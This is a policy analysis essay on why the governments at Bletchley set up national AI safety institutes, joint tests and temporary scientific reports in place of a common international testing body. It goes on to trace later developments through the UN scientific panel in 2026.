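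Britain did get more access later. Its institute, UK AISI, reported conducting several pre-deployment tests. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A mid-size country can evidently gain access through technical skill even when it cannot demand it. But Anthropic chose who received the model, and no foreign government had a right to it.

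### Partnerships in place of a common centre

When Britain launched its institute on 2 November 2023, the UK government listed two partnerships, one with the new American institute and one with Singapore. Under the Singapore partnership, the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority would work with the British institute on capabilities and tools for evaluating frontier models. The partnership followed agreements on emerging technologies and data that the two countries had signed earlier that year. The Center for AI Safety reported that Singapore was also starting a "sandbox" in which companies, academics and non-profit groups would evaluate AI systems together.

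The power explanation does not fit Singapore's decision well. Singapore had no leading developers to protect from foreign inspectors, and it was on good terms with Britain, so it could easily have asked London to do the testing. It preferred to learn how to do the work itself, as the summit's organisers had argued governments should.

Raimondo and Donelan signed the agreement between the American and British institutes on 1 April 2024. It is a memorandum of understanding, a document that records what governments plan to do without binding them as a treaty would. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises its terms. The institutes "intend to":

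- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods and infrastructure
- carry out at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model
- collaborate on technical research
- explore exchanges of staff
- share information across their work, as far as laws, regulations and contracts allow.

The two governments also planned to seek similar arrangements with other countries and to work on international standards for safety testing.

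Only the joint test had a number attached, and the number was small. Anyone can test a publicly accessible model, so the institutes could have run the test without persuading a company to show them anything new. The reference to contracts also matters, because if a company gave its model to one institute on condition that the results stayed there, the other institute would not receive them. The summary mentions no common budget, no joint staff and no duty to accept the other side's findings.

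In *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, Raimondo said she expected more partnerships to form a global network "built through numerous linkages between government-backed scientific institutions". Each government would keep its own institution and decide what to share. She called the memorandum the culmination of her commitment at Bletchley, then travelled to Belgium that Wednesday for a meeting of the Trade and Technology Council, a US-EU forum that did not include Britain.

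UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* then announced an office in San Francisco, closer to the companies, so that the institute could recruit there and continue to work "hand in glove with the US".

### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In October 2024 the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on the 22nd. This went further than the joint test in the memorandum, because the model was not yet public. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that their staff had access for a limited period and first ran trial tests on a small set of tasks, looking for technical problems that might hide what the model could do. They then corrected the instructions and software, ran the full tests, reviewed the results and gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release.

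The US and UK institutes worked more separately than jointly. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls their tests "separate but complementary", and MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes the testing as "parallel".

| Subject | American tests | British tests |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Multiple-choice research questions; mostly well below human experts, but sometimes above them when the model could use specialist software | Findings not published |
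| Cyberattacks | 40 public challenges; solved 32.5%, against 35% for the best comparison model | 47 challenges, 32 of them private; solved 36% of those at "apprentice" level, against 29% |
| Software and AI development | Improving other AI models; average score of 57%, against 48% | Private tasks; solved 66% of software engineering tasks, against 64% |
| Safeguards | Public methods of attack defeated them in most cases | Public and private methods routinely defeated them |

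On cyberattacks, the upgraded model looked slightly worse than its best rival in the American tests and better in the British ones. The American scores were 13 of 40 tasks (32.5%) for the model and 14 (35%) for the rival. By the institutes' formula, the standard error on a score of 13 out of 40 is about seven percentage points, so the one-task gap means very little. A common centre could have combined the two sets of challenges and measured the model more precisely, but it would have lost the comparison between independently designed tests, which Mian had considered valuable while the science was new.

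Britain published nothing on biology, which shows how little the partnership did for other countries. The two institutes may have exchanged those results privately, but other governments, such as Kenya's or South Korea's, could read only what the institutes published on 19 November, four weeks after the release. Those governments also had no say in the choice of tests. The institutes warned in the report that their findings were not a judgement on whether the model was safe to release, and Anthropic alone made that decision.

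US AISI and UK AISI (2024) followed this with a joint test of OpenAI's o1 before its release. Singapore joined them for a simpler exercise between October and November 2024, when all three tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights were already public. They used standard public benchmarks and, according to NIST, cared more about learning to run a test together than about the scores.

These tests rule out the strongest version of the power explanation. The US government knew that a British agency was examining unreleased American models, and it published the results jointly with that agency. It clearly did not object in principle to foreign officials testing American technology, at least when the officials came from a close ally and US government staff were testing the same model.

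### Refusal or preference

No public document shows that Washington vetoed a common testing centre, or that Britain formally asked for one. Biden had publicly backed the summit since June 2023, and British diplomats said the executive order had helped it. On the day of Harris's speech, Sunak told her it was "incredibly significant" (Harris 2023, *Remarks by the Vice President Prior to a Meeting*). Raimondo also welcomed the British institute in its launch announcement.

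Hosts and guests usually compliment each other in public, so the diplomats' comments and Sunak's courtesy are weak evidence. Washington reportedly gave warning of its institute months in advance, which is more useful evidence because it suggests that the Americans did not surprise their host. If Britain never formally asked for a hub, the warning may also explain why.

The closest the record comes to a refusal is the reported failure of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to give Britain the access it had requested, and no source shows that the US government told them to hold back. The executive order, Harris's speech and the founding of the American institute show only that Washington preferred American rules and testers. It still does, under a president with very different views on AI. Biden's order is defunct and the institute has a new name, but the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial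 Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) ordered officials to design a voluntary framework through which developers would give the federal government access to their most capable models. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) gave the access period as the 30 days before public release.

Washington's preference for testing American models itself was enough to defeat the plan for a British hub, because a hub that the United States did not rely on would have been just another national institute. That preference explains less well why Britain kept sole control of its own institute. Canada, Japan, Germany and the others could have helped fund it and taken seats on a governing board without American permission. The companies might have given a shared institute less access than they gave Washington, but they had promised Britain access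 before an American institute existed. As far as the public record shows, Britain did not offer those countries a share in the institute, and they did not ask for one.

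## The view that rivalry with China ruled out a global testing body

Canada, Japan or Germany could have joined a British testing centre without much risk to anyone's secrets, but China could not. A testing body without China would not have been global, because it would have left out one of the few countries whose companies could train the largest models. If China had joined, the body would have had to hide its tests for weapons risks, probably its most important work, from a member government. On this view, the governments at Bletchley had no good option for a global body, so each of them tested for itself.

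### The dispute over inviting China

Britain's foreign secretary, James Cleverly, visited Beijing on 30 August 2023 and argued that isolating China would be a mistake, according to China Daily's *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023). In September he confirmed that Britain had invited China to the summit. VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit* quotes his explanation that Britain could not protect its public from AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech".

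The invitation came the week after news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which he denied. Some Conservative MPs wanted the government to label China a "threat", HuffPost UK reported, but Sunak would only call it an "epoch-defining challenge".

A week before the summit, the former prime minister Liz Truss asked Sunak to withdraw China's invitation. In her letter, quoted in *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*, she wrote that Beijing saw AI "as a means of state control and a tool for national security". She reminded him that Oliver Dowden, by then his deputy, had decided in 2020 to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from Britain's 5G networks. *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reports that critics likened the invitation to "appeasement".

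These critics objected to Chinese officials even attending a meeting. A government under attack for that could hardly have offered to show those officials how it tests whether models can help with biological weapons. Cleverly's reasoning also applied to testing, since leaving China out of the tests would not make a dangerous Chinese model any safer. But ministers used it only to justify including China in the discussions.

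### Two meetings on 2 November

On the second day of the summit, Sunak chaired a session for like-minded countries and AI companies on security testing. Michelle Donelan chaired a parallel meeting where ministers from all 28 countries discussed the State of the Science report. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, attended Donelan's meeting but none of that day's public events. This caused some confusion in the press about whether China had refused to sign up to testing.

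Matt Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee a week later that there had been no disagreement. The organisers had always intended to hold a "like-mindeds-only" session. They added the meeting for all ministers when they realised the first day's subjects would need more time. He said they had "judged early on that it was never going to be appropriate" to discuss testing with China.

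Clifford had an interest in denying a quarrel, but his account fits the public record. It also means that the organisers never raised the idea of a common testing body with Beijing, so China did not turn one down. Rivalry affected the outcome because, months before the summit, British planners made probably correct but unchecked assumptions about what China and its rivals would accept.

### What the testing statement commits anyone to

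Ten countries and the European Union took part in Sunak's session. The countries were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Clifford counted nine, presumably because DeepMind belongs to Google. Seven of the nine had already made voluntary commitments to the White House, and the organisers added Mistral, a young French company, and Elon Musk's xAI.

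| Subject | What participants accepted | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Governments have an increasing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries", before and after release | Which models, which tests and which testers |
| Companies' duties | Developers are responsible for devising and conducting safety tests | When they must admit government testers, and what happens if a model fails |
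| Results | Governments plan to share them with countries where the model will be deployed, if they can do so safely | Who decides what is safe to share, and how quickly |
| Money | Governments plan to invest in public testing, "depending on their circumstances" | Any amount or date |
| Standards | Governments plan to work towards shared methods and, in due course, shared standards | Who would write them |

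Clifford told MPs that the companies had agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before release, and that anyone reading the statement would see they had agreed to provide access. But the statement does not contain the word "access". In it, the companies recognised the importance of collaborating on tests, which is weaker than promising to hand over a particular model by a particular date.

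Nobody could have enforced even the firmer version. The document is a chair's statement, in which Britain recorded what the participants had acknowledged and planned. It has no signatures, penalties or procedure for settling disputes. It refers to each country's "locally applicable legal frameworks", and Britain had no AI law. Clifford said the companies had entered the arrangement in good faith. If one of them had changed its mind, the governments could have done little more than embarrass it.

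The phrase "developed within their countries" also gives each government the main responsibility for models built on its own territory. The United States would oversee testing of American models, France of Mistral's, and Britain of those DeepMind built in London. Governments kept the right to protect their citizens from models developed elsewhere, but did not create a common body to test them all.

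The dilemma over China explains why a worldwide testing body was out of reach, but not why the like-minded governments did not found a smaller one. No Chinese official was present when they settled on national institutes. They could have founded a testing body whose members already had intelligence or military alliances with one another, and without Chinese staff, it could have kept secrets much more easily.

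Public comments from Germany, France and the European Commission suggest they did not particularly want an international testing body. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, the German government said it was "interestedly taking notice" of Britain's new institute. France offered to contribute through existing French and European testing programmes. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, named four foundations for international governance, including common testing procedures and the investigation of every significant incident, but she did not propose an organisation to provide them.

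Rivalry could still explain why the allies didn't found a body of their own if doing so would have offended Beijing and cost the summit China's support. This is plausible, because a permanent organisation that excludes China is more provocative than one closed session. But the organisers were willing to hold the closed session, and China still backed the Bletchley Declaration and the scientific report. The allies could also have waited a few months and founded their body after the summit.

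### Whether Chinese and Western models were in separate markets

Clifford called China's absence from the testing session "less about a disagreement, and more a jurisdictional issue". He told MPs that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and that no Western AI company served customers inside it. The session was meant to let governments agree intrusive tests with companies that operated in their jurisdictions, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic operated in China.

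Beijing would deal with Chinese models itself. Clifford, who had worked with Chinese officials before the summit, said China's rules were much stricter than any in the West, partly because a state without free speech has to restrict what a chatbot can say. He hoped that Chinese and Western testing standards would converge but thought it "unlikely that they would ever come under the same testing regime".

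In the same answers he also said that Britain and China had different political systems and no broad cooperation on security. He did not separate this reason from the argument about markets. If separate markets were the obstacle, it would shrink as soon as Chinese companies found customers abroad, which the Conservative MP Aaron Bell pointed out could happen. But sales abroad would not remove an obstacle caused by distrust, and they would make common testing more urgent without making it easier.

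Some models had already crossed the boundary, because anyone can download and adapt an openly released model without becoming a customer. Meta had openly released Llama 2 in July 2023, and the Chinese company Alibaba had done the same with Qwen-7B in August. In the month of the summit, the Beijing start-up 01.AI published a model with Llama's architecture. Clifford said the organisers had wanted Mistral at the testing session because of its focus on open models. So at least two companies in the "Western" universe, Meta and Mistral, were giving models away to users in the Chinese one.

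Clifford told MPs that open release was one of the hardest subjects of the summit, and explained opponents' concern that nobody can take back a model once it is released. The Chinese participants also disagreed about it. Wu called for developers to make AI available "under open-source terms". Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who chaired a discussion of unpredictable advances in AI, asked how anyone could prevent the misuse of large models that were open to everyone, according to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*.

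Once a Chinese developer has published a model's weights, British officials can download the model and run any test they like, including secret ones, without asking Beijing or joining an international body. But they can't do this before release, which is the only time a test of an open model can prevent harm. If a company in Hangzhou were about to publish a model that could help an amateur make a virus, testers in London would discover this no earlier than the amateur could, and only the company and the Chinese government would have had a chance to stop the release.

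Clifford was therefore right about which government could act on a Chinese model, but the harm from anything that government missed would not necessarily be confined to China. In 2023 he considered the risk from existing models relatively low, so the problem was not yet urgent. By November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was warning about "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He did not say whether the models were open, but their use had clearly spread beyond China.

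### What China proposed instead

Beijing was open to an international body. On 18 October 2023, two weeks before the summit, President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. In it, China supported discussions at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI, testing based on levels of risk, and a greater say for developing countries. China also opposed exclusive groups that held back other countries' AI development. The Initiative was a short statement of principles and did not describe how the institution would work, but it went further towards an international body than Britain publicly did that autumn.

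The day before Xi's announcement, the United States had tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China. The Biden administration had introduced the controls in 2022, citing national security, and they limited China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make its own, as InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) recounts. Beijing had reason to doubt an invitation to cooperate on AI safety from the allies of a government that was trying to restrict China's computing power. Xi still objected in July 2026, when he spoke against stretching national security in AI and putting one country's security above others'.

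The chip controls are better evidence for the rivalry explanation than the row over the invitation, because they cost both sides money and lasted through changes of government in Washington. They would also have made inspection harder to accept, because a body that measured AI development by counting chips would have told Washington how many China had obtained, and therefore how well the controls were working.

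At Bletchley, Wu said China was willing to contribute to an "international mechanism with broad participation". After hearing that Britain and the United States would each have an AI safety institute, Yi told the summit that every country should have something similar, "but that's not enough", and called for a network to connect them. Yi was a scientist and was not speaking for the Chinese government, but governments agreed to something close to his proposal in Seoul six months later. China was not among the members when the network first met.

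China proposed its own organisation in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an independent intergovernmental body based in the city (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the other founders. None of them had taken part in the testing session at Bletchley.

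António Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and told the conference that every nation needed a seat at the table. Xinhua is China's state news agency, so it had reason to quote his most favorable remarks.

WAICO is meant to promote international cooperation and make sure AI is beneficial, safe and fair. Neither Xinhua report mentions inspectors, tests of models or access to companies' systems. Xi's concrete offer at the conference was 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars for people from developing countries. WAICO does not plan to test models, so it doesn't face the problem of secret tests.

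WAICO still weakens the rivalry explanation. China got 29 countries to sign a founding agreement for an international body without waiting for its main rival to join. The like-minded countries could have done the same in 2023, and they had the advantage that most of the leading companies were already on their territory. Rivalry may even encourage countries to found such bodies, since each power has a reason to attract members before the other does. In that case, rivalry would mainly lead to several organisations instead of the single one proposed in 2023.

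### Direct talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, China and the United States began a new round of direct talks on AI. China's commerce ministry announced on the 24th that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue within their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Delegations from both governments had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024.

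President Donald Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The participants would "exchange views on risks and benefits", and their next exchange was due by November.

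Testing soon came up. In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The quotation comes from *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, but Mint's *US-China AI Dialogue* also lists model testing among the subjects. The Bletchley organisers had thought it would never be appropriate to discuss testing with China.

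Five days later, the US Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again, to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now needed licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States were exempt. Singapore had been one of the like-minded countries in Sunak's session. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

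The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen, China. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for human control of the technology, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. News reports on the meeting did not mention whether the formal exchange due that month had taken place. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December, in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

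### Whether the talks weaken the explanation

The talks show that the two governments can discuss how to test models before release despite their rivalry. Clifford had allowed for this when he said that standards might converge. But the talks took place three years after Bletchley, under a different American president and with much more capable models, so they are weak evidence of what either government would have accepted in 2023.

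Exchanging best practices and reporting incidents also require very little trust, because officials can share practices without revealing test questions or letting anyone examine a model, and each government can decide which incidents to report. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but did not agree to let inspectors into each other's missile bases until a 1987 treaty. If AI follows the same course, the incident channel could exist for decades without leading to common testing. Because the channel connects Washington and Beijing directly, the two governments also have less need for an organisation in London or elsewhere to bring them together.

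On balance, the talks support a narrow version of the explanation, in which China and the United States can cooperate but will not share security tests. A global body might not have needed them to share those tests. The United States and the Soviet Union were both founding members of the IAEA in 1957, during the Cold War, and the agency did not inspect their weapons. An AI body could likewise have left the secret tests to national agencies and run the other tests, whose results China and the United States would both have wanted.

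The comparison has limits, because the leading powers' interests diverge more in AI than they did over nuclear weapons. American opposition to global regulation is now a further obstacle. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which would make it difficult for Washington to join a global body with any regulatory role, whether or not China was a member.

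## Competing forums, and why the summit produced a report and not a permanent panel

A British-led organisation would have competed with existing international forums as well as with Washington and Beijing. By the autumn of 2023 the United Nations, the G7, the European Union and the OECD were all working on AI, and Britain belonged to all of them except the EU. Clifford conceded to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that AI had hardly been "absent from international debate" before Bletchley. On this explanation, a new body in London would have taken work or standing from at least one existing forum, and the governments at the summit were largely the ones that ran those forums.

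### What the other forums wanted

The UN wanted every state to have a say, including the many with no AI companies. António Guterres launched his High-level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023, the day Sunak announced the British institute. The UN's *FAQ* describes it as a temporary group of experts who studied international cooperation on AI and finished in 2024 with a report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. They proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue between governments. They also considered an international agency with powers to monitor and enforce, but did not recommend one at that stage. A British-led panel backed by 28 countries would have taken the main scientific job that the advisers wanted for the UN.

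The G7 wanted a voluntary code that rich democracies and their companies could all accept. Japan, which held the presidency, started the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023. On 30 October the leaders published eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct, which asked developers to test their models, report incidents and protect model weights. A regulator in London would have had to write a rival code or judge who was complying with this one. But the G7 had not appointed anyone to run the tests, so a British testing hub could have been useful to it. All the G7 countries attended Sunak's closed session on testing, which Clifford called the "G7-plus-plus track".

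In the autumn of 2023 the EU was still negotiating how the AI Act, a binding law, should treat general-purpose models, and its negotiators reached a deal in December. The Act allows the European Commission to demand information about such models, evaluate them and fine the companies that make them. The EU would not have let a regulator in London, in a country that had left the union in 2020, replace its own law. France, Germany and Italy were among the most likely partners for a jointly owned testing institute, and they were about to get a testing office in Brussels anyway.

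The OECD had published principles for AI in 2019 and hosted the secretariat of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), whose expert groups wrote reports on subjects such as data governance and the future of work. Canada and France had announced GPAI in December 2018 as the "International Panel on Artificial Intelligence", modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). It launched under its new name in June 2020, with Britain as a founding member, but never acquired anything like the IPCC's standing. A new panel in London would have taken over GPAI's original purpose, and governments had little reason, given GPAI's history, to expect a second attempt to do better.

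This explanation accounts well for the absence of an international regulator, which would have competed with the EU and the G7, and of a permanent scientific panel, which would have competed with the UN and GPAI. It is weaker for a common testing centre, because none of the four was testing frontier models in 2023. The evidence is also circumstantial. No public document shows the UN, the G7, the EU or the OECD asking Britain to hold back, and overlapping bodies are common in international politics. GPAI, for example, was created in a field where the OECD was already working.

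### The panel that British officials left to the UN

Just before the summit, the Guardian reported that British officials supported an IPCC-style panel, which Suleyman and Schmidt had proposed the week before. The newspaper added that "it is thought" the officials wanted the UN to oversee the panel's creation, but it gave no source. This is weak evidence, though it fits what Britain did a few days later. In the assessment's founding statement, *“State of the Science” Report* (2023), the UK government presented the assessment as a complement to the work of the UN, the OECD and GPAI, and promised that the analysis would inform the UN's advisory body.

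Clifford doubted that the UN could deliver in time. The next summit was six months away, and he expected the next generation of models soon afterwards. He told MPs that the organisers had wanted Yoshua Bengio as chair partly because Bengio saw the urgency and would commit to finishing the report by the summit.

These two views explain the outcome fairly well. If a permanent panel belonged to the UN, and the UN could not produce anything by May 2024, the summit needed something temporary that Britain could commission itself. The plan also seems to have shrunk in the last weeks. Papers leaked in mid-October described an annual report, but the 2 November statement committed the countries to a single report before the next summit.

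Officials who wanted a UN panel could have asked for one at Bletchley without harming Britain's own report. They did not, so British support for the idea may have been little more than sympathy.

### How the State of the Science report works

As chair, Bengio has more power over the report than any government. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), he decides the scope, picks the writers and has final say over the text. He also appoints senior advisers to guide the writing group. The secretariat inside the British institute recruits the writers, collects comments and coordinates the edits.

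Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. Each country nominates one person, and the panel meets at least twice for each report to comment on drafts. Clifford said Britain had asked for people without large commercial interests and expected mostly academics. If the members disagree, the chair looks for a consensus and then decides. A member who still objects can have the dissent printed in a footnote or appendix.

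Because the field moves quickly, the writers may cite high-quality work that has not been peer reviewed. The British state owned the text of the first two versions under Crown copyright.

When the UK government announced the rules, it described them as inspired by best practice at bodies such as the IPCC, but Clifford said he hesitated to make the analogy. The summit's report and the IPCC's assessments have similar aims but give governments very different roles.

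| Point | IPCC | State of the Science report |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Two UN organisations, with the General Assembly's endorsement | Britain, with the support of the countries at Bletchley |
| Participants | 195 member states | About 30 countries, which nominate advisers |
| Choice of authors | An elected bureau, mostly from governments' nominees | The chair |
| Comments on drafts | From outside experts and governments | From the nominated panel and other experts |
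| Final wording of the summary | Governments agree it line by line | The chair decides |
| Remaining disagreement | The panel explains the differing views and records them on request | Footnotes or an appendix |
| Time for a full assessment | Six or seven years | About a year |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |

Suppose the writers conclude that current models give amateurs real help in making a virus. At the IPCC, a government that disliked this sentence could hold it up in the plenary until delegates and scientists found wording everyone accepted. Under the British rules, the country's nominee could object twice and then ask for a footnote, but Bengio could still print the sentence unchanged.

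The IPCC's procedure takes time and makes its summaries longer. Authors answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing, and the IPCC (2024) publishes the answers. Governments then send another round of comments on the summary before they meet to approve it. In recent assessments, the summaries grew by 17% to 53% during government review and approval. The procedure allows the IPCC to present the result as an assessment that its members have endorsed.

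Bengio can offer governments no such endorsement, but he can respond to late developments. The January 2025 edition includes his note on o3, a model that OpenAI announced after the writers had finished. Thirty governments could hardly have agreed on the note in the few weeks before publication.

### Why governments that guarded their models could agree to it

The report reviews research that companies and academics have already released, so no developer had to give access to a model and no intelligence agency had to reveal what it knew about weapons.

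The report required no treaty or parliamentary vote. Britain recorded the agreement in a chair's statement, paid for the secretariat and asked each of the other governments to nominate one person. Clifford thought using outside experts mattered because it let all the countries take part "in an equal way". Rwanda's nominee had the same formal role as America's, although the two countries could never have been equal partners in testing.

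Governments also gave up no authority. A minister can ignore the report but cannot easily block it. Clifford called it a "track 2 process", the diplomats' term for talks between people who do not speak officially for their governments. China could therefore support the assessment on the same day that Britain kept Chinese officials out of the session on testing, and the United States could support it without letting foreigners judge its companies.

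The same features make the report easy for governments to disown. A government can truthfully say that it never agreed to any sentence in Bengio's report, which a member of the IPCC cannot say about an IPCC report. Nominees are meant to share and promote the findings at home, according to the list of members in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. That ties governments to the report much less closely than agreeing to its text would, and in July 2025 Australia's seat still had no nominee.

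### From the interim report to the 2026 edition

Bengio's group published the interim report in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit, so Clifford's decision to prioritise speed worked. According to the UK government, the report's panel included experts from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The full report, with around 100 contributors, followed on 29 January 2025, about a month later than planned.

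Publication every year or so still left the report behind the technology. Aaron Bell had raised this concern in November 2023, when he asked Clifford whether the process would be "instantly outdated". The International AI Safety Report, as it was by then called, got its first Key Update, a shorter document between full editions, in October 2025. The second full edition followed in February 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 nations with nominees on the panel, compared with 30 for the previous edition. The UN, the OECD and the EU also had nominees. The experts again had full discretion over the content.

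The ban on policy recommendations has been hard to keep. The 2026 edition favours combining several layers of protection against AI risks, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents. IISD, a Canadian think-tank that follows UN negotiations, treated this as a recommendation in *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*. The report's writers could reply that they were describing what the evidence supports. But when a report compares safeguards and finds one more reliable, a minister will naturally read that as advice.

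The assessment became a regular publication but did not get an organisation of its own. In January 2025 the UK government (2025) said it would keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a "suitable long-term international home". So governments accepted a British agency as a temporary host. IISD reported that the British institute still housed the secretariat a year later.

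### The UN creates its own panel

Governments accepted the advisory body's two main proposals in September 2024, when they adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. Settling the details took almost another year. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* describes several months of negotiations in New York before the General Assembly adopted the terms by consensus on 26 August 2025.

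The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The panel must publish an annual summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", almost the same phrase the IPCC uses to describe itself, and may also publish briefs on particular subjects. Military AI is outside its remit.

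They present the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, academics and civil society. According to the UN's FAQ, neither the panel nor the dialogue can regulate anyone.

The consensus ended in February 2026, when the United States demanded a vote on the General Assembly's appointment of the panel's members. It lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. According to AP (2026), the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, told the assembly, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies." She said the United States would support "like-minded nations working together" instead. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did Russia and China.

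By 2026 the United States regarded even a UN panel that could only summarise research as overreach. The State of the Science report had avoided this objection in 2023 because it carried no authority. The same view should not be attributed to the Biden administration, which had supported the report at Bletchley. But the vote suggests that a permanent panel founded in 2023 might have lost American support when the government changed.

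The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs on 3 March. The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, in time for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The report warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities.

Clifford had been right about the UN's speed. The UN took two years and eight months from launching its advisory body to publishing this report, while Bengio's group had needed about six months for its interim version. But almost all the delay came before the panel existed. The 40 members produced their report less than five months after the General Assembly appointed them. The slow part was negotiating the panel, which is an argument for having started the negotiation at Bletchley.

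### Whether the UN panel is the IPCC that people wanted in 2023

The panel is closer to an IPCC than anything founded at Bletchley. It has a mandate from all the UN's member states and answers to them. Its members are experts and not diplomats, which was one of Suleyman and Schmidt's main wishes.

The UN panel differs from their proposal in other ways. They wanted a panel that dealt only with safety and security, while the UN's covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights, education and culture. The group around them also wanted stable funding, but the General Assembly told the secretary-general to support the panel "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions. The resolution gives the panel no access to companies' models or confidential data.

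The UN panel also lacks the IPCC's most distinctive feature, negotiation of the text by governments. Governments appoint the members and can question the co-chairs up to twice a year, but the UN's FAQ states that the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". To win political support, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* had recommended a council that could change the wording of the annual report by a two-thirds majority, but the General Assembly did not adopt this idea.

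The Carnegie Endowment had argued in August 2024 that no single assessment could be fast, inclusive and scientifically rigorous at once. It wanted the UN to focus on legitimacy by involving member states deeply, as the IPCC does, while other groups worked faster. The UN instead chose a procedure much closer to that of Bengio's existing report. This made the panel quicker and kept the 193 member states from editing its text, but it left nobody doing the slower assessment with member states that Carnegie had proposed.

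There is a case for calling the panel an international body, because it belongs to the member states and has its own mandate, but its staff come from elsewhere in the UN system. The UN's digital office coordinates the secretariat, which includes staff from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO.

### Overlap and competition with Bengio's report

The UN panel's work overlaps with the International AI Safety Report. Bengio is involved in both, and both summarise much of the same research on dangerous capabilities and safeguards and avoid recommending policies. The UN denies that the panel duplicates other work, and its FAQ contrasts the panel's continuing assessments with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". That description does not fit the International AI Safety Report well, since it had already appeared in an interim version and two full editions.

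Otherwise, the two are quite different. Bengio's first report covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI in much more depth than a panel with seven subjects is likely to. The UN panel reaches governments that were never invited to Bletchley, and some of its findings matter most to them. NDTV's *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI* reported the panel's conclusion that most countries, including advanced economies, lacked the expertise to assess the most capable new models. Neither assessment can fix this, because those governments need someone to test the models, and both groups only read what testers publish.

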